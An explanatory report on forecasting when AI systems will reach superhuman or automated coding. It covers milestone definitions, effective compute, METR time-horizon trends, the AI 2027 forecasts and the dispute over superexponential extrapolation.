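# Forecasting when AI systems will reach superhuman coding, and how faster algorithmic progress changes the date

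## What the forecast asks and the ideas it uses

A superhuman coder is an AI system that does all the coding work of the best engineer at a leading AI company, much faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. Forecasts of when the first one will exist are part of wider research on AI timelines, meaning when machines will match or surpass people at various kinds of work. Coding gets special attention because AI companies make their systems largely by writing code. A system that took over a company's programming could speed up work on its own successors, so an error in this date carries over into forecasts of later AI developments.

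*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario built around this possibility, in which a fictional company uses each new model to speed up research on the next. Its supplement, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), divides AI research into two activities. Experiment selection means having ideas, ranking them and interpreting results. Experiment implementation means coding, running and monitoring experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to take over implementation first, because there is a lot of code to learn from and it is easier to check whether a program works than whether an experiment was worth running. In their main case, once there is a superhuman coder, human scientists still decide what to try, and large teams of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) do the rest.

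How much AI progress would speed up after that is in dispute. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* argues that software progress could plausibly keep accelerating even if hardware stood still, but only once AI systems can do all of AI research, not just coding. METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting events in general, how likely it was that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024. The specialists' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When they assumed that AI systems had come to outdo human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the specialists' barely changed,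 at 20.5%. METR warns that, with only eighteen respondents, these figures are no more than suggestive.

### Compute, algorithms and effective compute

Training compute is the amount of computation used to make a model. Forecasters count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. *AI 2027* gives 3 × 10²³ FLOP for OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the later GPT-4, nearly seventy times as much.

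Experiment compute is the computation that researchers use to test ideas. If a company has 10,000 chips and uses 7,000 to train its next large model, it can divide the other 3,000 among ten teams. Each team then tests its ideas on 300 chips, first in tiny runs to find bugs and then in larger ones, and only the ideas that still work go into the large model. But many innovations that look good at small scale disappoint at large scale, according to the experience of Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as cited in the Gradient Updates newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. A company short of experiment compute can therefore have plenty of ideas and programmers and still not know which ideas work.

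Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods, data and training recipes that gives the same capability from less compute, or more capability from the same compute. If training a model took 1,000 chips for a month last year, and better filtering of the training text now produces an equally good model with 500 chips in the same time, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Epoch AI prefers the term "software progress" because it thinks better data may explain more of the gain than better algorithms do.

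Effective compute combines the two:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

METR illustrates effective compute with a developer that uses twice the compute and also needs only half as much compute for a given performance. The new model is as good as one made with the old methods and four times the compute. On a logarithmic scale the factors add, so one doubling from compute and one from algorithms make two doublings. The algorithmic share is the fraction of this logarithmic growth that comes from algorithms, which here is one half. If efficiency had risen eightfold while compute doubled, effective compute would have grown sixteenfold and the algorithmic share would have been three quarters.

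Applying the idea raises two problems. First, someone has to judge when two models made by different methods perform equally well. Researchers have often compared how well each model predicts text, but this misses later improvements such as training a model to reason before it answers. METR instead asked its forecasters to imagine a panel of experts comparing the models' economic value. Second, a single efficiency figure is accurate only if a new method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large models, and Epoch AI reviews evidence that some important methods do not.

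### Time horizon and progress multiplier

Forecasters mostly measure AI coding ability by the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) follows METR in measuring that length by how long the task takes a human. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The model may finish those tasks in minutes, and it may fail at some tasks that take a person ten minutes while completing a few that take a day. Its 80% horizon will be shorter, because it can reach the higher success rate only on easier tasks. The doubling time is the calendar time it takes for the horizon to double. With a doubling time of six months, a one-hour horizon becomes eight hours after three doublings, or a year and a half.

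The progress multiplier measures how much AI speeds up algorithmic progress. In *AI 2027*, a company with a multiplier of 1.5 makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare a case where the leading AI project is allowed to use AI in its research with one where it is not allowed to use any AI from after 2024, and assume no large increase in compute in either case. The multiplier covers the whole research process, including the time people spend waiting for experiments to finish.

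The multiplier is a speed relative to human research. Suppose that under human researchers the cost of training a model of GPT-4's class halves every year. With a multiplier of 100, it would at first halve every 3.65 days. But if human research would have run into diminishing returns and physical limits after five to ten years, research at a hundred times the speed would reach the same limits after 18 to 37 days, having halved the cost perhaps five to ten times in all.

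### Labour, algorithms and overall progress

"Speedup" can refer to research labour, algorithmic progress or AI progress as a whole, and the three speedups can differ by a factor of ten or more.

Research labour is work such as writing code and setting up experiments. A large increase in it may speed up algorithmic progress by much less. For example, if a project needed two days of coding and three days of waiting for results and thinking about them, instantaneous coding would cut the total from five days to three, which is less than twice as fast. Real researchers would reorganise their work around faster coding, and Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for that. They suppose that a superhuman coder makes coding about a hundred times faster, and they estimate that algorithmic progress becomes five times faster, though they say the estimate is just a guess.

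Overall AI progress speeds up even less, because part of it comes from using more compute. *AI 2027* attributes about half of AI progress, as of early 2025, to algorithms. Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's writers, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that if algorithmic progress goes ten times faster while compute stays constant, overall AI progress goes only five times faster, since the half that came from adding compute has stopped. Both groups of forecasters in METR's survey also considered compute separately. They thought a marked acceleration in physical compute was unlikely, and saw more room for one in the improvements that developers make after a model's initial training.

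Sceptics object that algorithmic research needs compute for experiments, so a tenfold multiplier may be out of reach however many AI programmers a company has. Alexander accepts that limited compute would hold research back, but answers that intelligence still helps in many small ways when compute is fixed (the same researchers could at least think faster) and that these small gains compound. He offers as evidence what he calls armchair attempts to list such ways, and a survey in which AI researchers mostly said their work would go somewhat faster with AI help and no extra compute. This is thin evidence for a large multiplier. Epoch AI's newsletter guesses instead that compute will be a strong bottleneck, but leaves a good deal of room for disagreement.

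### From brain estimates to benchmarks

The earliest forecasters of this kind had no trend in AI ability to extend, so they estimated the brain's computing power and asked when machines would match it. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, took up the question in the early 1970s after finding that a mainframe was too slow for even simple stereo vision in real time. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that his first estimate for the brain, a trillion operations per second, struck people as horribly pessimistic at a time when AI researchers' computers ran at a million. His adviser, John McCarthy, thought that existing computers were powerful enough and that the field still needed theoretical breakthroughs.

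In the 1980s Moravec tried a better-grounded method. He compared the retina, whose function was fairly well known, with computer programs that detect edges and motion, and estimated its work at a billion operations per second. Scaling up to the whole brain by the number of neurons gave ten trillion. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, takes the brain to be 100,000 times larger than the retina, which gives a hundred trillion, a hundred times his 1970s estimate. His forecast date hardly moved between the 1980s and the 1990s, despite the higher requirement, because the price of computing had fallen faster than he had assumed. In the 1980s he expected a $10,000 computer to reach the brain's power by about 2020 or 2030, and in the 1990s he expected a $1,000 one to reach the higher figure by about 2030.

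Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, estimated that matching the human brain would take 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023. He estimated that simulating every neuron and connection would take a thousand times more. Such dates predict only when the hardware will be available. In Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil acknowledged that whether the software would exist was more controversial.

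In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra shifted the question from how much computation it takes to run a brain to how much it would take to train one. She also projected algorithmic progress, so her forecast used effective compute. Her median date for transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with effects at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's, was around 2050. According to Epoch AI, Alexander later argued that this may have been more than a decade too late because she had underestimated how fast algorithms and data were improving.

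Epoch AI published a model in 2023 that reduces the approach to a single comparison. Transformative AI becomes feasible in year *t* when

A(t) × I(t) × F(t) > T

where I is the money spent on the largest training run, F the FLOP that a dollar buys, A the gain in algorithmic efficiency since the starting year and T the requirement. With the model's figures for 2023, $61 million at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar buys about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the figure for GPT-4 above. Investment, hardware and algorithms all follow past trends here, up to assumed limits, and nothing that AI systems learn to do along the way changes their pace.

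Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE include that feedback. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from Kokotajlo and Lifland's AI Futures Project, describes how they work. Both models divide research on AI software and hardware into many tasks, and AI performs a growing share of them as effective compute rises. This automation adds to research effort, which raises algorithmic efficiency and so raises effective compute again. Each further gain takes more effort than the last, so the loop can speed up or fizzle out depending on the parameter values. Davidson's model forecast human-level AI in 2040 with its original settings, and forecasts it in the late 2020s or early 2030s with later data on compute and algorithms.

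Both models still took the compute requirement from the brain. By 2025 forecasters could instead use time horizons, whose growth across AI systems METR had charted over several years. For *AI 2027*, published that April, Lifland and Jurkovic estimated the time horizon a superhuman coder would need and extended the trend to that point. Their second method started from when AI systems would reach roughly the best human scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and added the time needed to get from there to real work inside a company. AI Futures Project considers benchmark trends better evidence about the requirement than comparisons with the brain, though it grants that such trends sometimes break and that benchmarks are only a proxy for real-world ability. Its December 2025 model keeps the feedback loop and adds experiment compute as an input, which the *AI 2027* timelines forecast had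 left out. Only some of the model's parameters rest on data and the others are intuitive guesses, but AI Futures Project argues that modelling is still worthwhile because readers can see each guess and replace it.

### The order of the work

The forecaster first defines a superhuman coder, because a looser definition gives an earlier date. They then extend the trend in task length and adjust for the gap between success on benchmarks and real engineering work. The resulting date assumes that AI progress keeps its present pace. To relax that assumption, the forecaster measures how much of past progress came from algorithms rather than compute, works out the effect of faster algorithmic progress with compute fixed, and estimates how much of such a speedup AI coders could deliver. They can check this estimate against studies of how much AI helps researchers today. Including the speedups expected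 before the milestone then makes the forecast date earlier. The final forecast is a range of dates with probabilities, which the forecaster can compare with other people's forecasts and revise as new measurements arrive.

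## Deciding what counts as a superhuman coder

*AI 2027* uses Lifland and Jurkovic's definition of a superhuman coder (SC). For an AI system to qualify, a company must be able to run 30 copies of it for each of the company's human research engineers, using 5% of its compute budget. On average, each copy must finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. The copies must also handle tasks from any researcher's area of expertise. Coding includes implementing experiments but not thinking of them or deciding which to run.

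### A company with 500 engineers

Suppose a company has 500 research engineers and 600,000 AI chips. To meet the definition, it must be able to run 15,000 agents on 30,000 chips, or two chips per agent. This limit excludes a system that matches the best engineer only when it uses a large share of the company's chips, which are also needed for training and experiments. It also makes the milestone easier to reach as a company buys chips. If the company doubled its compute and hired nobody, each agent could use four chips, and a system that had narrowly failed might pass without any improvement.

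The speed requirement applies to finished tasks, regardless of how fast the agent writes or "thinks". A job that takes the best engineer a 40-hour week must take an agent 80 minutes. If all the work could run in parallel, the 15,000 agents would do as much as 450,000 copies of the best engineer. AI Futures Project later restated the milestone in roughly these terms, as an AI that is as productive as the company would be if each of its coders were as good as the best one, worked 30 times faster and had 30 copies.

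More agents and faster agents help with different kinds of work. Fifteen thousand agents can fix 15,000 unrelated bugs at once. But if each step of a project depends on the step before, extra agents add little, and only the thirtyfold speed shortens the project.

Because the speed is an average, an SC may be slow at some tasks. Under Lifland and Jurkovic's summary of the milestone, it must still be able to do any coding task that the best engineer does. A system that wrote excellent training code but could not write efficient low-level code for the chips would not qualify, even if training code made up most of the company's programming.

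Human researchers would still choose what these agents work on. Lifland and Jurkovic expect the first SC to have at least as much research taste (skill at choosing experiments and learning from the results) as the median researcher at a leading company, but their definition does not require it. A forecaster who estimates how much an SC speeds up research therefore has to say how much taste it has. Without research taste, 15,000 fast agents might soon finish all the experiments their human managers had thought of.

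### The automated coder

In December 2025, AI Futures Project made a weaker milestone, the automated coder (AC), the main one in its coding forecasts. It described an AC as a system that can fully automate a company's coding work. The exact test is a thought experiment in which a company, as it is today, removes all its human coders and lets the AI use 5% of its compute. The AI is an AC if the company's work then goes as fast as it would with only human coders and no AI. Tying the test to today's company keeps the bar from shifting as companies buy more chips.

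*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) instead defines a company as having an AC when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses nearly the same words.

The thought experiment and the second wording both compare AI alone with people alone, while a real company has both. They therefore require much less than "replacing the staff", which suggests that the company could dismiss its engineers and lose nothing. The difference is large if Kokotajlo is right about coding uplift, which is how many times more productive engineers are at coding with AI help than without it. His median estimate in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* is an uplift of 20 when AC arrives, and AI Futures Project's full model gives 32 in its median case. With an uplift of 20, the 500 engineers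 and their AI would do the work of 10,000 unaided engineers, while AI that only just passed the test would do the work of 500 on its own. The company would then lose 95% of its coding output if it either laid off the engineers or gave up AI. It would presumably do neither, so AC could arrive without any layoffs.

An AI that equals human engineers when working alone could still gain a lot from working with them, probably because it does most kinds of task very fast and a few kinds slowly or badly. Those few limit it when it works alone, but in a mixed team the engineers can spend all their time on them.

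Lifland calls SC only "somewhat stronger" than AC, although AC corresponds to the output of 500 ordinary engineers and SC to that of 450,000 copies of the best engineer. Both descriptions can be right if AI that can already do the work soon becomes faster and cheaper. Lifland and Jurkovic's median estimate for this step was four months.

AI Futures Project has said little about why it switched, beyond noting that AC has a weaker efficiency requirement and seems the more appropriate milestone. But there are good reasons for the change. Both thresholds of 30 in the SC definition are arbitrary, since nothing in particular happens at 30 that would not happen at 20 or 40. AC marks the point where AI can do the whole job at an acceptable cost, and the December 2025 model treats later gains in coding efficiency as part of what happens after AC. The switch does make forecasts harder to compare. If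 someone's 2026 forecast for AC is earlier than their 2025 forecast for SC, part of the difference comes from the easier milestone.

### Endpoints that cover more than coding

Before *AI 2027*, Lifland defined his endpoint by AI's effect on research, asking when the progress multiplier would reach about five. He argued that nearly full automation of research engineering would raise it that far if the AI also had the research taste of a median researcher at a leading company.

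This endpoint is closer to what most people want to know, which is how fast AI will improve, but it is a poor measure of coding ability. A company with an SC might never reach a fivefold speedup if it had too few chips for experiments. Another company might reach it while human engineers still wrote the difficult code, if its AI were very good at choosing experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland later guessed that an SC would speed up algorithmic progress fivefold, which means the two endpoints would be reached at about the same time. If compute is a tighter bottleneck than they expect, the fivefold speedup would come later than the SC.

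In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Thomas Kwa forecasts when AI will be able to do 99% of the tasks in AI research and development (R&D). His model does not separate research taste from software engineering, so the milestone covers more than AC does. It is weaker in another respect, since people still do the last 1%. The model never reaches 100%, because of the way it relates the automated share *f* to effective compute *E*:

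f / (1 − f) = (E / E₅₀)^v

Here E₅₀ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and *v* measures how strongly automation increases as AI improves. If *v* is one third, which is within Kwa's range, going from 99% to 99.9% automation takes about a thousand times more effective compute. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% takes about a thousand times more again, and no finite amount of compute reaches 100%.

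Kwa chose this form to be conservative. AI Futures Project's model uses a similar curve for coding, but with a ceiling above 100% (105% by default), so at some level of capability AI can do every coding task. Kwa finds the 105% somewhat arbitrary. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead later argued that a ceiling of exactly 100% would mean people always do some important coding tasks better than AI, which they consider unrealistic. Both sides have a point, but the dispute matters less for a 99% milestone, which AI can reach without being able to do every task.

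Kwa also assumes that automated tasks take almost no time and that people divide their time among the rest, so automating a fraction f of tasks makes research labour 1 / (1 − f) times as productive. At 99% automation, productivity rises a hundredfold, and the 500 engineers would do the work of 50,000. By the same formula, Kokotajlo's uplift of 20 at AC corresponds to 95% automation. The comparison is rough because AI Futures Project's model covers only coding and lets extra work on automated tasks compensate slightly for too little work on others. Still, it suggests that automating 99% of AI R&D is the harder milestone by amount of work done, even though it leaves some tasks to people.

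The superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which can automate all of AI R&D, is a stronger milestone than any of these. AI Futures Project requires a SAR to qualify as an AC and also, using another 1% of compute, to provide research taste as good as the company would have if all its researchers were as skilled as its best one. It dropped the requirement in *AI 2027* that a SAR also be 30 times faster and more numerous. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) focuses on SAR, so its November 2026 forecasts are mainly about research as a whole rather than coding.

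### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system's work and still set the research priorities.

This is far weaker than AC. An intern of this kind can be very useful even if engineers still have to break projects into well-defined pieces, help when the system gets stuck and take on the jobs that last for months. Help Net Security (2026) reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that more than half of the successful agent tasks in the range of four to eight hours needed human intervention. So even if the agents had succeeded at 80% of such tasks, they would have completed fewer than 40% unaided. That may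 be good enough for an intern, but an AC would have to manage with no human coders, and an SC would have 15,000 agents working at a speed that leaves people little time to step in.

### How anyone would know

Companies reach nearly all these milestones internally first. Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when the leading company will have an SC internally, but they extrapolate from the time horizons of public models. They estimate that companies are 1.2 months ahead of their public releases, with an 80% range from about a week to six months, and they move the internal date earlier to account for this. An outsider who waits for a release could therefore learn of an SC half a year late. The gap may also include the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. In a comment on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, a reader suggested that the version METR uses in its tests is probably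 well behind what the companies use internally.

The company could test for a superhuman coder fairly directly. It would draw a sample of coding tasks from every team, time its best engineers on them, and then measure how fast the agents finished the same tasks and how many agents it could run on 5% of its compute. This would be expensive for long projects, but it wouldn't require guessing what would have happened without AI.

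AC is harder to verify because no company will dismiss its engineers or ban AI as a test. A company could randomly assign similar projects to AI working alone and to people working without AI, but few would want to slow down real projects that much. Another reader of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* doubted there would ever be a clear moment when companies preferred to lay off their engineers, and asked whether a tenfold or hundredfold speedup before then would count as automated coding. By Kokotajlo's figures, a tenfold speedup would not be enough, because he expects uplift to reach 20 by the time of AC. A hundredfold speedup without AC would mean his figure was far too low.

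The automated share in Kwa's model can't be observed directly either. He proposes estimating it from records of people using coding agents, from randomised trials of how much AI helps, or by asking employees of AI companies. Measuring a fivefold speedup in algorithmic progress also requires a comparison with research done without recent AI, but nobody will be working that way by the time the speedup arrives.

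Even with access, such estimates are imprecise. In late 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, but added that it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, points out that AI's takeover of AI research has no single starting moment, though he thinks it is still useful to speak of a point where it has clearly begun. A forecaster can treat AC the same way, by stating in advance what evidence would show that it has been reached and accepting that the date may be uncertain by some months.

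Benchmark scores cannot settle whether a milestone has been reached, because the milestones refer to a company's own work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI systems' time horizons are two or three times shorter on randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies than on METR's tasks, and that this gap is not growing quickly. On software tasks where success is easy and cheap to check, the horizon seems to be about 20 times longer than on METR's. A company could therefore get astonishing results on easily checked tasks and still be well short of AC. The technology writer Ramez Naam is more pessimistic. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the gap is widening, and that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extensions of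 METR's trend predict. Both sources agree that typical company work is harder for AI than METR's tasks, so a test on a company's own tasks should give a later date than a test on a benchmark.

The share of code that AI writes is an even worse guide, although companies can measure it easily. Suppose an engineer spends ten hours of a 40-hour week writing code and the other thirty deciding what to build, reviewing changes and finding out why things broke. If AI does 80% of the writing and nothing else changes, the engineer saves eight hours and becomes 1.25 times as productive. The company can truthfully report that AI writes most of its code, but it still needs the engineer. Even if AI did 80% of all the engineer's work instantly, the engineer would be five times as productive, a quarter of the uplift that Kokotajlo associates with AC.

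## Extending the trend in task length to a date

Only a test on a company's own work can show whether it has a superhuman coder, but a forecaster also needs a measure with past values to extrapolate from. METR's time horizon is one such measure, with estimates for models going back to 2019. Lifland and Jurkovic call the simpler of their two methods "time-horizon extension" because it extends this trend to forecast when a superhuman coder will arrive.

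### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), used 170 tasks that a program can score. Sixty-six, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, take a person between one and 30 seconds. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours. The remaining seven are the RE-Bench research tasks, all rated at eight hours.

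Professionals with an average of about five years' experience then attempted most of the tasks, making more than 800 attempts that took 2,529 hours in total. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. For 21 tasks, researchers estimated the length instead.

AI agents attempted each task about eight times. Where a task has a graded score, METR sets a pass mark at the level of human performance, so that every attempt is a success or a failure. For each model it then fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

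p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* the length of the task, *h* the model's 50% horizon and *β* a measure of how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is eight hours and *β* is 1. The model's odds of success are then even on eight-hour tasks, two to one on four-hour tasks and four to one on two-hour tasks. Four to one is 80%, so the model's 80% horizon is two hours.

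Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, but the gap can be wider. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Its 80% horizon was about the same as those of older models. Lifland and Jurkovic use the 80% horizon, which makes sense for a system that must work with little human checking.

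METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that both horizons are predictions from the fitted curve. METR may have few tasks of about those lengths.

The result also depends on whose time METR measures. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on some of METR's own software issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix them than the code's maintainers did. The AI agents succeeded as often as the contractors' times would predict, but less often than the maintainers' times would predict. A four-hour horizon based on contractors might therefore correspond to 13 to 48 minutes of work for someone who knows the code.

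In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's human sample is very small and biased, and that its tasks are unrealistic. How far a poor sample would shift the forecast date depends on the kind of error it caused. If METR overstated every human time tenfold, correcting the error would add 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months at one doubling every four months. But if the error grew with the length of the task, the doubling time would be wrong too, and the forecast could be off by years.

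### The newest horizons and doubling times

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for its o3 in 2025. It doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days, and the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days. They are more confident in the slope than in any single model's horizon, because a set of tasks that happens to be easy for AI raises the estimates for all models together.

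The latest models in that study were already above the trend line. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a new set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models. Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error.

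Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) refitted the trend in October 2026 for *The Customer Is the Builder*, a study of whether companies will use coding agents to build software they now buy. Using models released since 2023, they got a doubling time of 129 days (95% interval 102 to 154 days). At that rate the horizon grows about sevenfold a year. The highest estimate in the series is for a model released in April 2026, with a 50% horizon of 17.4 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. Malo and colleagues left that model out of their fit because METR considers its measurements reliable only up to 16 hours.

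In November 2026 METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". That also makes them harder to forecast. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse when the work called for judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

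The faster growth of recent years may also be limited to certain kinds of work. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures of AI capability, but these measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and developers can easily train models by trial and error. That is a reason to trust the faster trend more for coding than for AI research as a whole.

### From a trend to a date

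If the doubling time stays constant, the calculation is short:

time to go = doubling time × log₂(required horizon / current horizon)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings still needed. Lifland and Jurkovic started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025, the figure for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They chose a doubling time of 4.5 months as a compromise among 7 months for the whole period since 2019, 3.5 months for the few models since 2024, and 2.5 months on SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of coding problems.

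Lifland's central estimate of the required horizon was ten years of work. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 20,000 hours, or 80,000 times the starting horizon. Reaching it takes 16.3 doublings. At 4.5 months each, they take 73 months, so the trend reaches the requirement in April 2031. Jurkovic thought one and a half months of work, about 250 hours, would be enough. That takes ten doublings, or 45 months, which gives December 2028.

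The doubling time matters just as much. Lifland and Jurkovic's 80% range for it was 2.5 to 9 months. The trend would take about 3.5 years to reach Lifland's requirement at the fast end of that range and about 12 years at the slow end.

Lifland and Jurkovic then add their four months for speed and cost and subtract 1.2 months for the companies' internal lead, which raises Lifland's figure from 73 months to 76. His simulation nevertheless gave a median of 2027, partly because it let AI speed up research along the way and partly because successive doublings took less time in many runs.

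This second possibility is superexponential growth. Lifland gave it a 45% probability and Jurkovic 40%, with 10% from each for growth that slows down and the rest for a constant doubling time. In the superexponential case each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so with a first doubling time *T* and *n* doublings to go,

time to go = T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, Lifland's 73 months would fall to 37, and the date would move from April 2031 to April 2028. If each took 10% more time instead, reaching the same task length would take 168 months, until 2039.

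A forecaster using 2026 measurements can start with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes in April 2026 and a doubling time of four months. The table compares the results with those from the 2025 inputs, before any adjustment for cost, internal models or help from AI.

| Starting point | Required horizon | Doublings | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025: 15 minutes, 4.5 months | 1.5 work-months | 10.0 | 45 months (December 2028) | 29 months (August 2027) |
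| March 2025: 15 minutes, 4.5 months | 10 work-years | 16.3 | 73 months (April 2031) | 37 months (April 2028) |
| April 2026: 3 h 6 min, 4 months | 1.5 work-months | 6.3 | 25 months (May 2028) | 19 months (November 2027) |
| April 2026: 3 h 6 min, 4 months | 10 work-years | 12.7 | 51 months (July 2030) | 29 months (September 2028) |

The newer inputs bring the dates forward by seven to nine months if the doubling time is constant, but push them back by three to five months if it shrinks, even though AI improved faster than expected. The dates move back because the doubling time on the 2025 superexponential curve would already have fallen to about 3.2 months by April 2026, while the new calculation starts again from four months. But the four-month figure is an average over several years, so it would be longer than the current doubling time if doublings were getting shorter.

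### The dispute over shorter doublings

The choice of curve changes Lifland's 2025 forecast by about three years, so the claim that each doubling will be shorter than the last needs good support. As part of the case, Lifland and Jurkovic cite the shorter doubling time since 2024, though they admit that it rests on few data points. Kwa and colleagues suggested that the cause might be training models to act as agents. Such training could keep the growth rate high, or it could give a one-time boost that ends when the easy gains are used up. Neither would by itself make each doubling shorter than the last, since the trend could move to a faster constant rate.

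The other part is an argument about skills. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* observes that people do long projects by dividing them into stages, remembering what they have done and changing the plan when something goes wrong. Someone who can do this for a month can probably do it for two. An AI system that learned these skills might therefore need much less improvement to go from one-year tasks to two-year tasks than from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, going from a week to a year takes about 60% as long as going from an hour to a week, although task length grows roughly 40 to 50 times in both cases.

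This may not be true of AI. Lifland and Jurkovic note that AI systems have so far relied more on knowledge and less on general reasoning than humans do. There are also far more examples of short tasks to learn from than of year-long projects. The idea that human ability has no horizon doesn't quite fit METR's definition either, because the people in METR's tests also succeeded less often on longer tasks. By METR's method they had a horizon of only about an hour, though AI Futures Project attributes this to the participants' unwillingness to spend months on artificial tasks for limited pay.

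In 2025 a computational physicist who had worked through the forecast's code published a long criticism of this curve. The curve's horizon becomes infinite at a finite date, because the doubling times (4.5 months, 4.05, 3.65 and so on) never add up to more than 45 months. On Lifland and Jurkovic's central values, an AI system would therefore meet any time-horizon requirement, even a million years, by December 2028.

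This does not necessarily invalidate a curve that forecasters use only up to a certain threshold. A more serious problem is that the measured starting horizon hardly affects the date. If the best model in March 2025 had managed only tasks of 15 nanoseconds, its horizon would have been 60 billion times shorter than the measured one. It would have needed 52 doublings to reach ten work-years, but on this curve they would have taken 45 months instead of 37. A reader who tried this in the actual simulation, which also includes the other growth curves, still got a most likely date in 2026 and a median of 2035.

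The date depends strongly on the 10% reduction per doubling, which the original simulation treated as fixed. Lifland's requirement would take 51 months to meet with a 5% reduction and 28 months with a 15% reduction.

The critic also compared the curves with METR's past data. The superexponential curve fitted badly when it combined shrinking doubling times with the simulation's speedup from AI research. Without that speedup, and with its parameters free to vary, the same kind of curve fitted well, with each doubling time about 8% shorter than the last. Another curve with three parameters, whose growth also accelerates but never becomes infinite, fitted well too. The first curve gives an infinite horizon before 2030, while the second gives a horizon of a few months in 2030. Eleven data points were too few to determine which curve was right.

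The forecasters replied that they preferred their other method, which starts from RE-Bench, to the simpler time-horizon extension. This only partly answers the criticism, because that method also includes a time-horizon calculation with the same choice of curves. Lifland disagreed with the critic about broader methodology but accepted several of the points. He changed the model to treat the rate at which doubling times shrink as uncertain, and agreed that a graph shown with *AI 2027* did not represent the model's output. His updated time-horizon model of May 2025 moved the median from 2027 to 2029, with an 80% range from 2026 to 2052. In December 2025 he and Jurkovic added a notice saying that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement because there was not enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

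The next year's measurements did not settle whether the doubling time is constant or shrinking. Starting from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025, a constant 4.5-month doubling time predicts 1 hour 51 minutes in April 2026, and the superexponential curve predicts 2 hours 21 minutes. METR's estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes is above both, but METR had changed its tasks between those dates, and the error in one model's horizon can easily be larger than the difference between the two predictions.

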